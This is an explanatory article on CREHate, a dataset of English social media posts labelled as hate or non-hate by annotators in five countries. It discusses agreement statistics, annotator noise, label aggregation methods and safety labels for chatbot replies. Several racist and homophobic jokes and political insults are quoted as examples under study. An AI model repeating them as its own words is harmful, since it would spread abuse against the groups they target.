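# CREHate: English hate speech posts labelled in five countries

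## What is CREHate, and how was it built?

CREHate (Cross-cultural English Hate speech dataset) contains 1,580 English social media posts. Each post has five labels of hate or non-hate, one each from Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore, the United States and South Africa. Five people from each country vote on a post, and the majority vote becomes that country's label. Nayeon Lee and colleagues at KAIST, in South Korea, and Cardiff University built the dataset to find out whether people who share a language also agree on what counts as hate speech in it. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024) report in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* that all five country labels match on only 56.2% of the posts.

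### Labels, votes and ground truth

A hate speech classifier is a program that classifies posts as hateful or not. Developers usually start with a language model already trained on a large amount of text, such as BERTweet, which was trained on 850 million tweets. They then train it further on posts that people have labelled. For each post, the model outputs a probability that the post is hateful, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to move that probability towards the label. After some passes through the data, the developers test the model on labelled posts they had held back and count how often its classifications match the labels.

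The label used as the target in training and as the answer key in testing is called the ground truth. For hate speech, the ground truth for a post is only a record of how certain people, paid to read it, answered. A classifier that scores 90% agrees with those people on 90% of the test posts, but we can't tell from the score alone how well it would agree with other people.

The annotators who label posts often disagree. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), the source of most of CREHate's posts. SBIC's annotators all worked from the US or Canada, but they agreed only 76% of the time on whether a post was offensive. Standard training and scoring methods require one label per post, so dataset builders typically collect several votes and keep the majority answer.

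There is a decent statistical argument for majority voting. If five annotators each judge a post correctly 80% of the time, independently of one another, at least three will be right about 94% of the time. But this calculation assumes that the post has a correct label and that the annotators' mistakes are unrelated. Five people who have never heard of a local insult will probably all miss it, and a vote won't help. Voting also discards the margin, so a post that split the annotators three to two gets the same label as one on which all five agreed.

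So it matters who labels the posts, but the annotators' country is unknown for six of the seven earlier datasets of toxic English that Lee and colleagues list. The exception is SBIC. They judge that the posts in all seven come mostly from the US, though for six they infer this from who uses Twitter, Reddit and Gab, without checking where the people who wrote the posts lived.

Better evidence comes from *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 75 hate speech datasets in eight languages, 29 of them in English. Using location data from Twitter, the survey found that authors in the US and the UK are heavily over-represented relative to the world's English speakers. This estimate is based on only the 50,116 English tweets whose authors could be located, about 8% of all posts in the English datasets. The researchers attribute the imbalance partly to Twitter's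 unrepresentative users and partly to compilers of English datasets, who tend to ignore geography when they sample. Compilers of Arabic and Spanish datasets who favour one country usually do it on purpose. Ignoring geography can hide differences in meaning. The survey gives the example of a short form of "Pakistani" that is a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan and a racial slur in the UK.

### From translated tests to a dataset of its own

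CREHate grew out of a May 2023 workshop paper, *Hate Speech Classifiers are Culturally Insensitive*, in which Lee, Jung and Oh trained one classifier each on Korean, English and Arabic data. They then machine-translated each test set into the other two languages and ran the matching classifier on each translation. They scored the results with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses hateful posts or flags harmless ones. On the English posts, which came from SBIC, the English classifier scored 0.87. On translations of the same posts, the Korean classifier scored 0.56 and the Arabic one 0.45. Across all the pairings, F1 dropped by 26% to 48%.

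It is hard to tell how much of that is due to culture. The team found no link between translation quality and F1, but their inspection suggested that only about 70% of the translations properly conveyed the original. Each classifier had also been trained on a different dataset, with its own targets and labelling rules. The team listed as a further limitation that "English" covers several countries whose people may not share a background, and they proposed using human annotators from different cultures as the next step. CREHate follows that proposal by having people from different countries label the same posts in English, so that only the annotators vary.

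The first version followed in August 2023, under a title that began *CReHate: Cross-cultural Re-annotation*. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) had people in the five countries relabel 980 posts from SBIC, and reported that all five countries agreed on 59.4% of them. They acknowledged that SBIC's posts came from platforms with mainly American audiences, and said they were already collecting posts from elsewhere. The final version adds 600 of these country-specific posts to the 980 relabelled ones. It won a Best Resource award at NAACL 2024, a major conference on language technology.

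People often confuse the figures from the two versions, partly because their names differ by only one capital letter. Consensus was 59.4% on the 980 posts in the 2023 version and 56.2% on the 1,580 posts in the 2024 version. The lower figure is not evidence that the countries came to disagree more, because the 2024 version includes posts that the 2023 version does not.

### Choosing the posts

The team picked one country from each of five continents. Political scientists count Australia, the UK and the US as part of the core Anglosphere. English is also an official language in Singapore and South Africa, but it isn't the main language for many people there.

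SBIC holds 44,671 posts. To find offensive material, Sap and colleagues drew on subreddits (Reddit forums) devoted to offensive jokes, existing collections of abusive tweets, and Gab and Stormfront, two sites with documented white supremacist communities. Three annotators judged each post. The annotators were 82% White, and Sap and colleagues state that they view bias and power from a US perspective.

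Lee and colleagues sampled 980 of these posts, balancing the targeted groups across seven categories, including race, gender, disability, age and victims of violence. They kept a 2:1 ratio of hateful to non-hateful posts because they wanted to analyse hate speech. However, SBIC has no hate label. It records whether a post is offensive and whether it targets a group, so the ratio is strictly one of targeted to non-targeted posts, as judged by North American annotators. Lee and colleagues wanted to find out whether annotators in the other four countries would agree.

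To collect the country-specific posts, the team first surveyed local people in Australia, the UK, Singapore and South Africa. The US needed no additional posts, given where SBIC's posts come from. The team asked respondents which groups attract hate in their country and which hateful words refer to those groups, covering race or ethnicity, gender or sexuality, and religion or culture. They continued until they had at least 20 keywords per country. Respondents also named the social media and news sites that are popular where they live.

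The team used these keywords to collect comments from Reddit and YouTube, none older than 2020. The Reddit comments come from national and city forums, such as those for Singapore, Melbourne and Cape Town. The YouTube comments come from the channels of news organisations, such as Sky News and GB News for the UK, and SABC News and eNCA for South Africa. Australia has only one channel, Sky News Australia, because the other outlets that people named do not allow comments. Each comment was assigned to the country of its forum or channel. Nobody checked where the commenters lived, so a comment under a Singaporean news video could have come from anywhere.

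The team then drew 300 comments per country at random, balanced between the two platforms, and had two people from that country label each one. They kept 50 comments with zero hate votes, 50 with one and 50 with two, which gives 150 per country and 600 in all. They used these votes only to select comments for the real annotation.

### Collecting the votes

Lee and colleagues recruited 1,061 annotators through three crowdsourcing platforms. Each annotator had to be a national of the country they labelled for, live there, and have spent most of their life there. About 400 people labelled for the UK and about 100 for Singapore, so the average British annotator cast about 20 of the counted votes and the average Singaporean nearly 80. A few unusually strict or lenient annotators could therefore sway the Singaporean labels more easily than the British ones.

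At least for the first version, applicants from Singapore and South Africa, but not the other three countries, also had to pass an advanced English test, because 10–15% of pilot participants there had failed one.

Before starting, annotators read a definition that the team credits to the United Nations. Under it, a post is hate speech if it is offensive and targets a person or group for an "inherent" characteristic. The characteristics listed are race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and any other factors that may threaten social peace. Posts that are merely offensive, such as a crude insult to one man for being clueless, count as non-hate. However, the guidelines' example of hate is a post that suggests getting rid of liberals instead of guns, and being a liberal is not really an inherent characteristic.

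The instructions also asked annotators to label from their cultural perspective and to "try to think how the people from your nationality would think". A country label is therefore partly a guess about compatriots' views rather than a personal opinion. This could make annotators within a country agree more, if they have similar ideas of the national norm, and make countries differ more, if those ideas are stereotypes. Neither effect can be measured, because the dataset has no second round that simply asked annotators "do you find this hateful?"

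Annotators labelled posts in batches of 15, choosing "hate", "non-hate" or "I don't know". About 3–7% of the raw answers were "I don't know". This probably understates how often annotators were unsure, because the instructions encouraged them to choose a side and warned that the team might reject the work of anyone who repeatedly answered "I don't know". A British annotator who had never heard of a South African party mentioned in a post, for example, therefore had a reason to guess.

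Each batch contained attention checks. Some told the annotator which answer to click. Others were ordinary posts on which all earlier annotators in all five countries had agreed, and a different answer counted as a failure. Lee and colleagues discarded the work of anyone who failed a check. This is a sensible way to remove careless clicking, but the second kind of check will also remove the occasional careful annotator with an unusual view, which if anything makes the remaining annotators look more alike.

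They also limited each person to less than 5% of the total annotations (1% in the first version). It is unclear whether "total" means the whole dataset or one country, but one country makes more sense. The finished dataset contains 39,500 annotations, and 5% of that is 1,975, which is more than the number of posts, so nobody could reach the limit. Within a country, 5% comes to 395 posts.

The team collected votes until every post had five valid ones, hate or non-hate, from each country. The majority vote in each country became that country's label for the post, giving 7,900 country labels in total.

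The public *CREHate* repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site, contains the country labels, the raw annotations, separate files for the re-annotated and country-specific posts, the keywords from the survey, and the code for the team's experiments. The dataset card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models, lists the licence as CC BY-SA 4.0. Anyone may copy and adapt the data, including for commercial use, if they credit the team and release adaptations on the same terms. The raw annotations are arguably the most valuable part because they let other researchers see how close each majority vote was, which the final labels don't show.

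### Two posts that divide the countries

One of the re-annotated posts is a joke: "Why did they plant trees in harlem? For free public transit." It contains no slur. To see what is wrong with it, a reader has to know that Harlem is a historically Black part of New York and recognise the old racist comparison of Black people to monkeys. The country label is hate in Australia, the UK, Singapore and the US, and non-hate in South Africa.

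The pattern is reversed for a post from the South African set. Its author wonders when people will see that the EFF (Economic Freedom Fighters, a left-wing South African party) is a terrorist organisation and not a political party. The post's label is hate in South Africa and non-hate in the other four countries.

Lee and colleagues present both as posts that require local knowledge, which is a natural reading. South African annotators may not have recognised Harlem, and most people in the other four countries have presumably never heard of the EFF. But a political party is not an inherent characteristic, so an annotator who knew about the EFF could still follow the definition and answer non-hate. Annotators gave no reasons for their votes, and the labels don't show how close each vote was. The Harlem joke would be a much weaker example if the South African annotators had split three to two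 than if they had all agreed.

### Why the rates do not carry over to ordinary posts

CREHate's 1,580 posts are a different mix from what people would see online. Two thirds of the SBIC sample targets a group. The other 600 posts, which are country-specific, come from searches for groups and words that local people associate with hate, which favours comments that outsiders will struggle to understand. Of these, 200 were included because two people from the same country had already disagreed about them. This selection raises the disagreement rate by design. It is an efficient use of the annotation budget for a study of disagreement, since labelling plainly harmless posts in five countries would reveal little.

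Sap and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 4% of online content is toxic. If 4% of posts were toxic, and the five countries disagreed on those as often as they do in CREHate and agreed on all the others, they would disagree on fewer than two posts in a hundred. This is a rough figure, and the real one could be higher because posts that look harmless in one country can be offensive in another. CREHate includes no random sample of posts from which to measure it.

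## How far do the five countries disagree, and is country the cause?

All five countries agree on 56.2% of the posts in CREHate. Four agree and one dissents on another 25.5%, and the remaining 18.3% split three to two. Lee and colleagues also report that pairwise agreement, the share of posts to which two countries give the same label, averages 78.8%, which makes the disagreement seem much smaller.

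Both figures describe the same labels. Five countries make ten pairs. If one country dissents from the other four, four of the ten pairs disagree. In a three-two split, each of the three disagrees with each of the two, which makes six. The average disagreement between two countries is therefore

0.255 × 0.4 + 0.183 × 0.6 = 0.212

or 21.2%. Unanimity gets harder with every extra country, however alike the countries are, so pairwise agreement is the better guide to how far apart they stand. It is highest between Australia and the UK, at 83.7%, and lowest between Singapore and South Africa, at 74.0%. Australia, the UK and the US agree with one another on 81% to 84% of posts. No pair that includes Singapore or South Africa gets above 80%.

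Some of this disagreement comes from differences in strictness. Lee and colleagues compared each pair of countries using a McNemar test, which takes only the posts the two countries labelled differently and checks whether one country called more of them hate. The difference was significant in eight of the ten pairs. The test doesn't measure how often two countries disagree, so a pair could differ on a quarter of all posts and still show no significant result if the differences ran equally in both directions.

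In the 2023 version, Lee and colleagues found that among posts at least one country labelled hate, Australia labelled 79% as hate and the US 69%. This ten-point gap means the two countries disagreed on at least a tenth of those posts.

Agreement also depends on where the posts come from. It averages 80.5% on the re-annotated posts and 76.2% on the country-specific ones. Among the latter, it is lowest on the Australian posts (72.9%) and highest on the South African ones (78.5%), although British and American annotators presumably know more about Australia than about South Africa. But raw agreement overstates how well countries agree on the South African posts, because fewer of these have hate labels and countries agree easily about harmless posts. Of the South African posts that at least one of two countries labels hate, both label about half as hate, compared with about two thirds for the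 re-annotated posts.

The "I don't know" answers suggest that local knowledge matters. On the South African posts, Australians gave this answer about 14% of the time and Britons 13%, compared with 4% for South Africans.

### How often would two random panels disagree?

Even two panels from the same population will often disagree. If 60% of people in a country would call a post hate, a panel of five of them will have a majority for hate 68% of the time, so two such panels will give the same label only 57% of the time. Any comparison between countries has to allow for this.

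Lee and colleagues measured agreement between mixed panels, which ignore nationality. For each post, they drew two panels of five votes at random from all 25, took the majority in each, and counted how often the two majorities matched across the dataset. Over 100,000 repetitions, the two panels agreed on an average of about 81% of posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

Two randomly mixed panels disagree on about 19% of posts, and two countries disagree on about 21%, so most of the disagreement between countries is no more than any two small panels would show. All five countries agree on 56.2% of CREHate's posts, and 61% is a much fairer comparison for that figure than 100%. The 61% is a rough estimate of how often five mixed panels would all agree, assuming their disagreements fell into four-one and three-two splits in the same proportions as the countries' do.

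The gap averages about 2 points but varies widely between pairs of countries. Compared with mixed panels, Singapore and South Africa agree 7 points less often (8.4 standard deviations), the UK and Singapore agree 4 points less often, and Australia and the UK agree 3 points more often. Random draws of the votes would almost never produce a spread this wide, so Lee and colleagues are right that the differences are not just random variation among individuals. They also attribute the differences to culture, but the test shows only that votes from different countries are not interchangeable, which could have several explanations.

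Another problem with the test is that it shuffles votes rather than people. An unusually strict annotator's votes are scattered across many mixed panels, whereas in the country labels they all count for the same country. With so few people labelling for Singapore, the standard deviation of 0.8 points probably understates how much the results could vary with who was recruited.

Second, Lee and colleagues don't state whether the same vote could be in both panels. If it could, the panels would share one vote on average, and a rough calculation suggests that this would reduce their disagreement by a little over a tenth, or around 2 points. That is as large as the whole average gap, but too small to explain the 7 points for Singapore and South Africa. Since the raw votes are public, anyone could rerun the test with panels that share no votes.

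The country-specific posts can be checked separately by comparing the two versions of the dataset. On the 980 SBIC posts in the 2023 version, mixed panels agreed 82.7% of the time and countries 80.5%, a gap of 2.2 points. Combined with the 2024 figures, this implies that mixed panels agree on roughly 78% of the 600 country-specific posts and countries on 76.2%, again a gap of about 2 points. So annotators in general seem to disagree more on the country-specific posts, but country doesn't seem to matter much more than it does on the SBIC posts. This makes sense, since the team chose a third of these posts because two annotators from the same country had disagreed about them.

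The most useful comparison would be between two panels from the same country. If two Singaporean panels agreed with each other on 90% of posts, Singapore's 74% to 77% agreement with other countries would be strong evidence of a distinct Singaporean view. If they agreed on only 76%, country would explain little of the disagreement. CREHate doesn't allow this comparison, because two panels of five would need ten votes per post and it has only five from each country.

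### Does agreement fall with cultural distance?

Lee and colleagues' main evidence for a cultural cause is a correlation with the cultural distance index, which Kogut and Singh devised in 1988 to study how companies enter foreign markets. The index draws on Geert Hofstede's research on work-related values. A value of zero means two countries have identical norms, and a value near 1 is the average distance between countries.

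| Pair | Pairwise agreement | Cultural distance |
|---|---|---|
| Australia–UK | 84% | 0.144 |
| UK–US | 82% | 0.446 |
| Australia–US | 81% | 0.015 |
| South Africa–US | 80% | 0.344 |
| Australia–South Africa | 78% | 0.344 |
| UK–South Africa | 78% | 0.458 |
| Australia–Singapore | 77% | 3.842 |
| Singapore–US | 77% | 3.653 |
| UK–Singapore | 77% | 3.484 |
| Singapore–South Africa | 74% | 2.178 |

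Across the ten pairs of countries, agreement falls as distance rises, with a correlation of r = −0.658 (p = 0.039). An r of −1 would mean a perfect straight-line fall, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

However, the p-value assumes ten independent observations, and these pairs share countries. Each country appears in four pairs, so anything odd about the Singaporean annotators affects four of the ten points. Those four pairs all have distances above 2, while the other six are below 0.5, so the correlation mostly reflects the Singaporean annotators' lower agreement with those from every other country.

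Lee and colleagues don't report the correlation without Singapore, but recalculating it from their rounded figures gives r of about −0.48 over the remaining six pairs. With so few pairs, a correlation that size could easily arise by chance. The relationship is reversed among Singapore's own four pairs, where South Africa is culturally closest to Singapore by this index but agrees with it least.

The correlation adds very little to the observation that Singapore is different. Culture could still be relevant, since an index of workplace values may be a poor measure of the differences that matter for insults.

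### Who the annotators were

The annotators from the five countries differed in more than nationality. The team recruited them through Prolific in Australia, the UK and South Africa, Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) in the US, and Tictag in Singapore. It balanced them by gender but not by age or race.

| Country | Platform | Aged 20–29 | Largest racial group | Krippendorff's alpha | Mean agreement with the other four |
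|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | MTurk | 3% | White, 87% | 0.462 | 80% |
| UK | Prolific | 28% | White, 89% | 0.425 | 80% |
| Australia | Prolific | 52% | White, 68% | 0.408 | 80% |
| South Africa | Prolific | 73% | Black, 77% | 0.351 | 78% |
| Singapore | Tictag | 60% | Asian, 100% | 0.344 | 76% |

Some direct evidence suggests that the platform mattered. The American annotators came from MTurk, where the team accepted only "Masters", a status for highly experienced workers. They answered "I don't know" less than half as often as annotators elsewhere. On South African posts, they gave that answer about 3% of the time, less often than the South Africans themselves, though they are unlikely to have known more about South African politics. Lee and colleagues suggest that experienced workers avoid the option, and acknowledge that using a single platform per country may have biased the annotations.

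Still, platform and age don't explain the whole pattern. The American annotators came from a different platform than the Australians and were much older, yet the two groups agree on 81% of posts. The South Africans came from the same platform as the Australians and the British but agree with them on only 78%. When Lee and colleagues grouped all the annotators by one attribute at a time and compared the groups' majority labels, they found significant differences by country, race, gender and education, but not by age.

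Race is harder to rule out as the cause, because it nearly coincides with country in this dataset. Every Singaporean annotator is Asian, and hardly any annotators outside South Africa are Black. One could compare White and Asian Australians, but for Singapore, the country that differs most, the effect of country can't be separated from that of race or platform.

Another possible cause is noise. Krippendorff's alpha measures how consistently annotators agree with one another, after allowing for chance:

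alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict. In CREHate, a little under half of the country labels are hate, so two votes cast at random would disagree about half the time. Singapore's alpha of 0.344 therefore means that two Singaporeans disagree on about 33% of posts, compared with about 27% for two Americans.

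The more a country's annotators disagree with one another, the less stable its majority labels are. More of its posts are decided by a three-two vote, which five different people might have reversed. Its labels will therefore match any other country's less often, even if the two countries hold the same range of views.

The figures fit this explanation rather well. The average of two countries' alphas correlates with their pairwise agreement at about 0.85, again calculated from rounded figures, which is stronger than the correlation between agreement and cultural distance. Singapore and South Africa have the two lowest alphas, and they are also the pair that agrees least. This isn't proof either, because the same objection about shared countries applies and both measures come from the same votes. But anyone persuaded by the cultural distance result should find this one more persuasive.

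In *Seeing Hate Differently*, Cai and Zafarani (2025) compared individual annotators in CREHate instead of majority labels, and found that two Singaporeans agree less often than a Singaporean and an American. One would expect the opposite if Singaporeans shared a distinct standard of hate speech. Cai and Zafarani conclude that no single cultural factor can explain how people perceive hate.

Low agreement within a country may have cultural causes, though. Singapore has large Chinese, Malay and Indian communities, which the dataset records under the single heading "Asian", and Singapore's annotators include Christians, Buddhists, Muslims and people with no religion. They may disagree because they see different things as hateful, or because they read less carefully or found the slang harder to follow. Some inconsistency is normal. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research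 on annotator disagreement, cites a 2025 study in which annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks. CREHate doesn't show whether the same person would label the same post the same way twice, so it can't separate people who hold different views from people who answer erratically.

### Evidence from memes and from 21 countries

Two other projects avoid some of these problems. Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024), in *Multi3Hate*, followed CREHate's method with 300 memes and annotators from the US, Germany, Mexico, India and China. They recruited all 445 annotators through Prolific, so the platform can't explain the differences between countries. They also had the captions translated so that people could label the memes in their own country's main language.

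All five countries agreed on 44% of the memes. Pairwise agreement averaged 74%, from 78% for the US and Germany to 67% for the US and India. Mixed panels agreed on 79%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The average gap is therefore about 5 points, more than twice CREHate's, and for the US and India it is about 12. (The published split of the memes implies average agreement nearer 72%, so one of these figures is slightly off, but this would only widen the gap.)

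Noise is also a weaker explanation here. The alphas range only from 0.39 to 0.47, and although Mexico has the lowest, Germany and Mexico are one of the three pairs that do not agree significantly less often than mixed panels. This is better evidence than CREHate's that something about the countries matters, as one would expect when the countries differ more.

It isn't clear how much of that is culture in the sense of shared norms. Translation could contribute, although Bui and colleagues had native speakers check the captions. They also showed memes that divided the US and India to seven people with ties to both countries and asked them to explain the disagreement. About 85% of the explanations fell under themes such as social norms, sensitivity about minorities, and stereotypes that don't exist in one of the countries, while only 5% concerned language errors. But these people knew that the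 two countries had disagreed, and someone asked to explain a disagreement between Americans and Indians will naturally look for a cultural reason. They also couldn't know whether a particular three-two vote had happened by chance.

*D3CODE* (2024) starts instead from the idea that people in the same demographic group can hold quite different values. The dataset contains offensiveness ratings by 4,309 people in 21 countries, which the researchers grouped into eight regions. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment behind it in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*. Participants, who all came through one platform, each rated 40 social media comments from a pool of about 4,500, half of which the team had picked because they were likely to cause disagreement. Participants also filled in a questionnaire on how much weight they give to six moral concerns, including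 care, loyalty, authority and purity.

Participants from different regions differed in how offensive they found the comments, even after the team controlled for gender, age and socio-economic status. But participants' moral values mattered far more than their region. Those values also explained part of the regional difference, because people in different regions placed different weight on care and purity. Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues (2018) had already reached a similar conclusion in *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual*.

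Moral values have an advantage over region in this comparison, because the questionnaire measures each person separately while a region groups Singapore with India, and a finer measure will usually predict individual ratings better. Even so, the result suggests a plausible explanation for CREHate's numbers. If people's judgements depend mostly on values that vary widely within every country but only somewhat between countries, two mixed panels will disagree often, and panels from two different countries only slightly more often. CREHate's annotators answered no moral questionnaire, so nobody can test this on their votes. The closest substitutes in the dataset are religion and political orientation, and Lee and colleagues found no significant difference in labels by either.

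## Does the disagreement rule out a single correct label?

Disagreement alone doesn't rule out a single correct label, because people also disagree about questions that have one right answer. Two annotators may split over a post because one clicked carelessly, because one didn't understand it, or because both understood it and judged it differently. If an annotator would change their vote after rereading the post, or after someone explained the reference in it, the vote was a mistake and the post may still have a correct label. Disagreement directly challenges the idea of a single correct label only if it would remain after both rereading and explanation.

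Nobody can apply this test to CREHate's votes, because the evidence on why the annotators disagreed is indirect.

### Reasons inferred from the disputed posts

Lee and colleagues examined 400 of the 692 posts on which the five countries weren't unanimous. Half of the 400 were re-annotated posts and half were country-specific ones. Two team members chose the most likely reason for each disagreement from a published list, then discussed the posts on which they differed until they agreed.

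| Reason | What it covers | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Mockery that says the opposite of what it means | 31.7% |
| Personal bias | Divisive topics, such as politics | 27.3% |
| Swearing | Words that hurt some readers and not others | 10.0% |
| Incomplete post | Missing information, including local knowledge | 8.0% |
| Word play | Puns and similar jokes | 5.8% |
| Noise | Plainly wrong labels | 4.5% |
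| Rhetorical question | Questions that make a point | 4.0% |
| No context | References to something outside the post | 3.5% |
| Other | | 5.2% |

Noise is careless labelling, and annotators may not have understood the posts with missing information or context, 11.5% in all. Disagreements over personal bias and swearing look more like differences in judgement. Sarcasm could lead to either misunderstanding or a difference in judgement. One disputed comment from the British set reads "Gays have cards? are they sparkly?" Some annotators may have missed the mockery, or they may all have seen it and disagreed about whether it was hateful.

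These percentages are uncertain because the two researchers inferred the reasons from the posts without asking any annotators. Before their discussion, their Cohen's kappa was 0.556, on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, so they often saw different reasons in the same post. They acknowledge inferring personal bias from the topic, so 27.3% is roughly the share of disputed posts about divisive subjects. They also didn't classify the 888 posts on which the countries agreed. If sarcasm and politics are just as common in those posts, they don't explain the disagreement.

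The figure for noise is probably too low because it covers only obvious mistakes, such as a hate label on a harmless description of children in an ice cream advert. It misses careless votes on difficult posts, which look the same as considered ones. Two mixed panels also disagree nearly as often as two countries do, so many of these posts may have divided the countries mainly because there were only five votes per country.

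The "I don't know" answers are better evidence of missing knowledge because they come from the annotators themselves. Britons gave this answer 10.4% of the time on the Singaporean posts and Singaporeans 3.4%, a gap similar to the one between Australians and South Africans on the South African posts. The pattern did not hold on the British posts, where Singaporeans gave the answer slightly less often than Britons did. Lee and colleagues also found more of these answers on posts that divided annotators within a country, which suggests that some of the counted votes on those posts were guesses.

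### One true label and fallible annotators

The traditional view is that each post has a true label, which annotators report with some errors. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate those errors without knowing the true answers. They were interested in patient records, but researchers have since used their model to build many methods for combining annotators' votes.

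The model gives each annotator a confusion matrix. This is a table of how often that person answers hate or non-hate when the true label is hate, and how often when it is non-hate. The model also assumes that, for a given true label, the annotators' errors are independent. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains how Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible label:

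P(label | votes) ∝ P(label) × P(vote 1 | label) × … × P(vote n | label)

P(label) is how common the label is overall, and each later term comes from one annotator's confusion matrix. Suppose hate and non-hate are equally common, one annotator who is right 95% of the time votes hate, and two who are each right 60% of the time vote non-hate. Hate scores 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 and non-hate scores 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. Hate is therefore about 89% likely to be the correct label, even though two of the three annotators voted non-hate.

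Nobody knows the confusion matrices in advance, so the algorithm starts by guessing the labels, for example by majority vote, and estimates each annotator's error rates from those guesses. It then uses the error rates to revise the labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

The best argument for this approach is that a minority of annotators sometimes understands a post better than the majority. If only two of the five South African annotators recognised the racist comparison in the Harlem joke, their votes should count for more. But the model isn't given the correct labels, so it estimates each annotator's reliability from how well they agree with the others. An annotator who understands every post but consistently uses a different threshold for hate speech will therefore get a low reliability estimate, like one who makes many mistakes.

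Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, showed this with simulated annotators, 80% of them in one group and 20% in another. The more items the two groups truly disagreed on, the worse the standard methods recovered the smaller group's view. Their method, NUTMEG, estimates one true label per group and recovered most of both groups' views. However, the simulation assumed that each group has exactly one view of each item, so it can't test whether real groups do.

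### Disagreement as information

Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, argue that dataset builders should stop treating disagreement as error by default. In the weak version of their perspectivism, builders collect many people's labels but may still reduce them to one. In the strong version, they keep all the labels for training and testing. The paper argues mainly that using a majority label presents a few annotators' opinions to many users as fact and discards minority views.

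They apply this to medicine as well as language, citing research in which doctors looking for ischaemia (a lack of blood supply) in recordings of brain activity agreed with a kappa of only 0.29. But a patient either has ischaemia or doesn't, so low agreement can't by itself show that a question has no right answer.

Perspectivism also makes careless labels hard to detect, because a random click can look like a minority view. Basile and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem. They recommend at least 12 annotators for yes-or-no questions, so that a majority can be statistically significant. CREHate has five annotators per post in each country, and five coin flips would all match one time in sixteen.

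### A written rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that a dataset's builders should decide in advance what they are asking annotators to do. A researcher studying beliefs about hate speech needs descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own beliefs and disagreement can be a finding. A social media company with a policy to enforce needs prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply a written rule. Disagreement then means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear.

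In an experiment to illustrate the difference, three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 tweets. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. The second group followed detailed guidelines and agreed 93.7% of the time. The third had only a short definition of hate speech and agreed 72.5% of the time.

CREHate's annotators also received a short definition with a few examples, so they probably applied their own standards much as the third group did. Detailed guidelines might well have removed a lot of the disagreement, including some between countries. That agreement wouldn't make the guidelines right, since people can apply a bad rule consistently. Someone also has to choose the rule, and people who disagree about what counts as hate will disagree about which rule to choose.

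### One correct label per country

CREHate mixes these approaches. Its definition of hate speech is prescriptive, its request for a cultural perspective is descriptive, and it gives each post one label per country, as if each country had one correct answer.

Giving each country its own label still assumes a single truth, but for the people of one country instead of all English speakers, so the same objection applies. If Singapore's annotators split three to two, the country's label leaves out the view of the two who were outvoted, just as a global label can leave out Singapore's view.

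Defining the groups more carefully doesn't necessarily help. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) asked Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women to label tweets containing a slur used against their own community that some members have reclaimed. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, compared with 0.34 to 0.46 within CREHate's countries. Only 21 people took part and reclaimed slurs are an unusually hard case, but people in the same community clearly didn't all label the tweets the same way.

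The same votes can also produce opposite labels, depending on whether a builder pools them all or takes the majority of the country labels. If a hypothetical post got 2, 2, 5, 2 and 2 hate votes out of five in the five countries, the pooled label would be hate (13 out of 25), although four of the five country labels would be non-hate. With 3, 3, 0, 3 and 3 hate votes, the pooled label would be non-hate (12 out of 25), although four country labels would be hate.

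Both ways of counting are defensible. Pooling gives every annotator equal weight, so one unanimous country can outweigh four divided ones. Counting one vote per country gives a narrow majority the same weight as a unanimous one. Neither method weights countries by population, which would give the US far more influence than Singapore.

### Labels for an AI assistant's replies

Developers of AI assistants face similar choices with the harmlessness labels they use to train assistants and build safety classifiers. These labels mark an assistant's replies as safe or unsafe. CREHate contains no such replies, so its percentages don't apply to them, but the possible causes of disagreement and the problem of how to count votes do.

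In *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had people in the US rate 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The 104 annotators who passed quality checks each rated the chatbot's last reply in every conversation. About 60% of their ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. In-house safety experts also labelled the conversations and disagreed with the annotators' majority on 34% of them. In 4% of conversations, only the majority's label was unsafe. In 30%, only the experts' label was unsafe, so a builder who took the majority as ground truth would pass these conversations.

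This disagreement may come from different understandings of "unsafe" rather than different values. The experts define the guidelines for annotators, so they should know best what the developer means by the word. The questions also covered topics such as brand promotion, which many people wouldn't consider a safety problem.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple model to each annotator's labels in the same data to find which features of a conversation led that person to answer "unsafe". Some annotators marked safe replies as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although their task was to rate only the reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without clearly refusing, and the policy didn't specify whether that was acceptable. Groups of annotators also differed. For example, when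 a user insisted that the Earth was flat and the chatbot kindly steered the conversation to Mount Everest, Millennials were more likely than older annotators to call the reply unsafe.

Developers can correct a misunderstood task with better instructions and an unclear policy with a clearer one, but a difference in values requires a decision about whose view to follow. Like Lee and colleagues, Oesterling and colleagues inferred the reasons for disagreement without asking the annotators. They defend this by citing evidence that people often can't accurately report how they make decisions.

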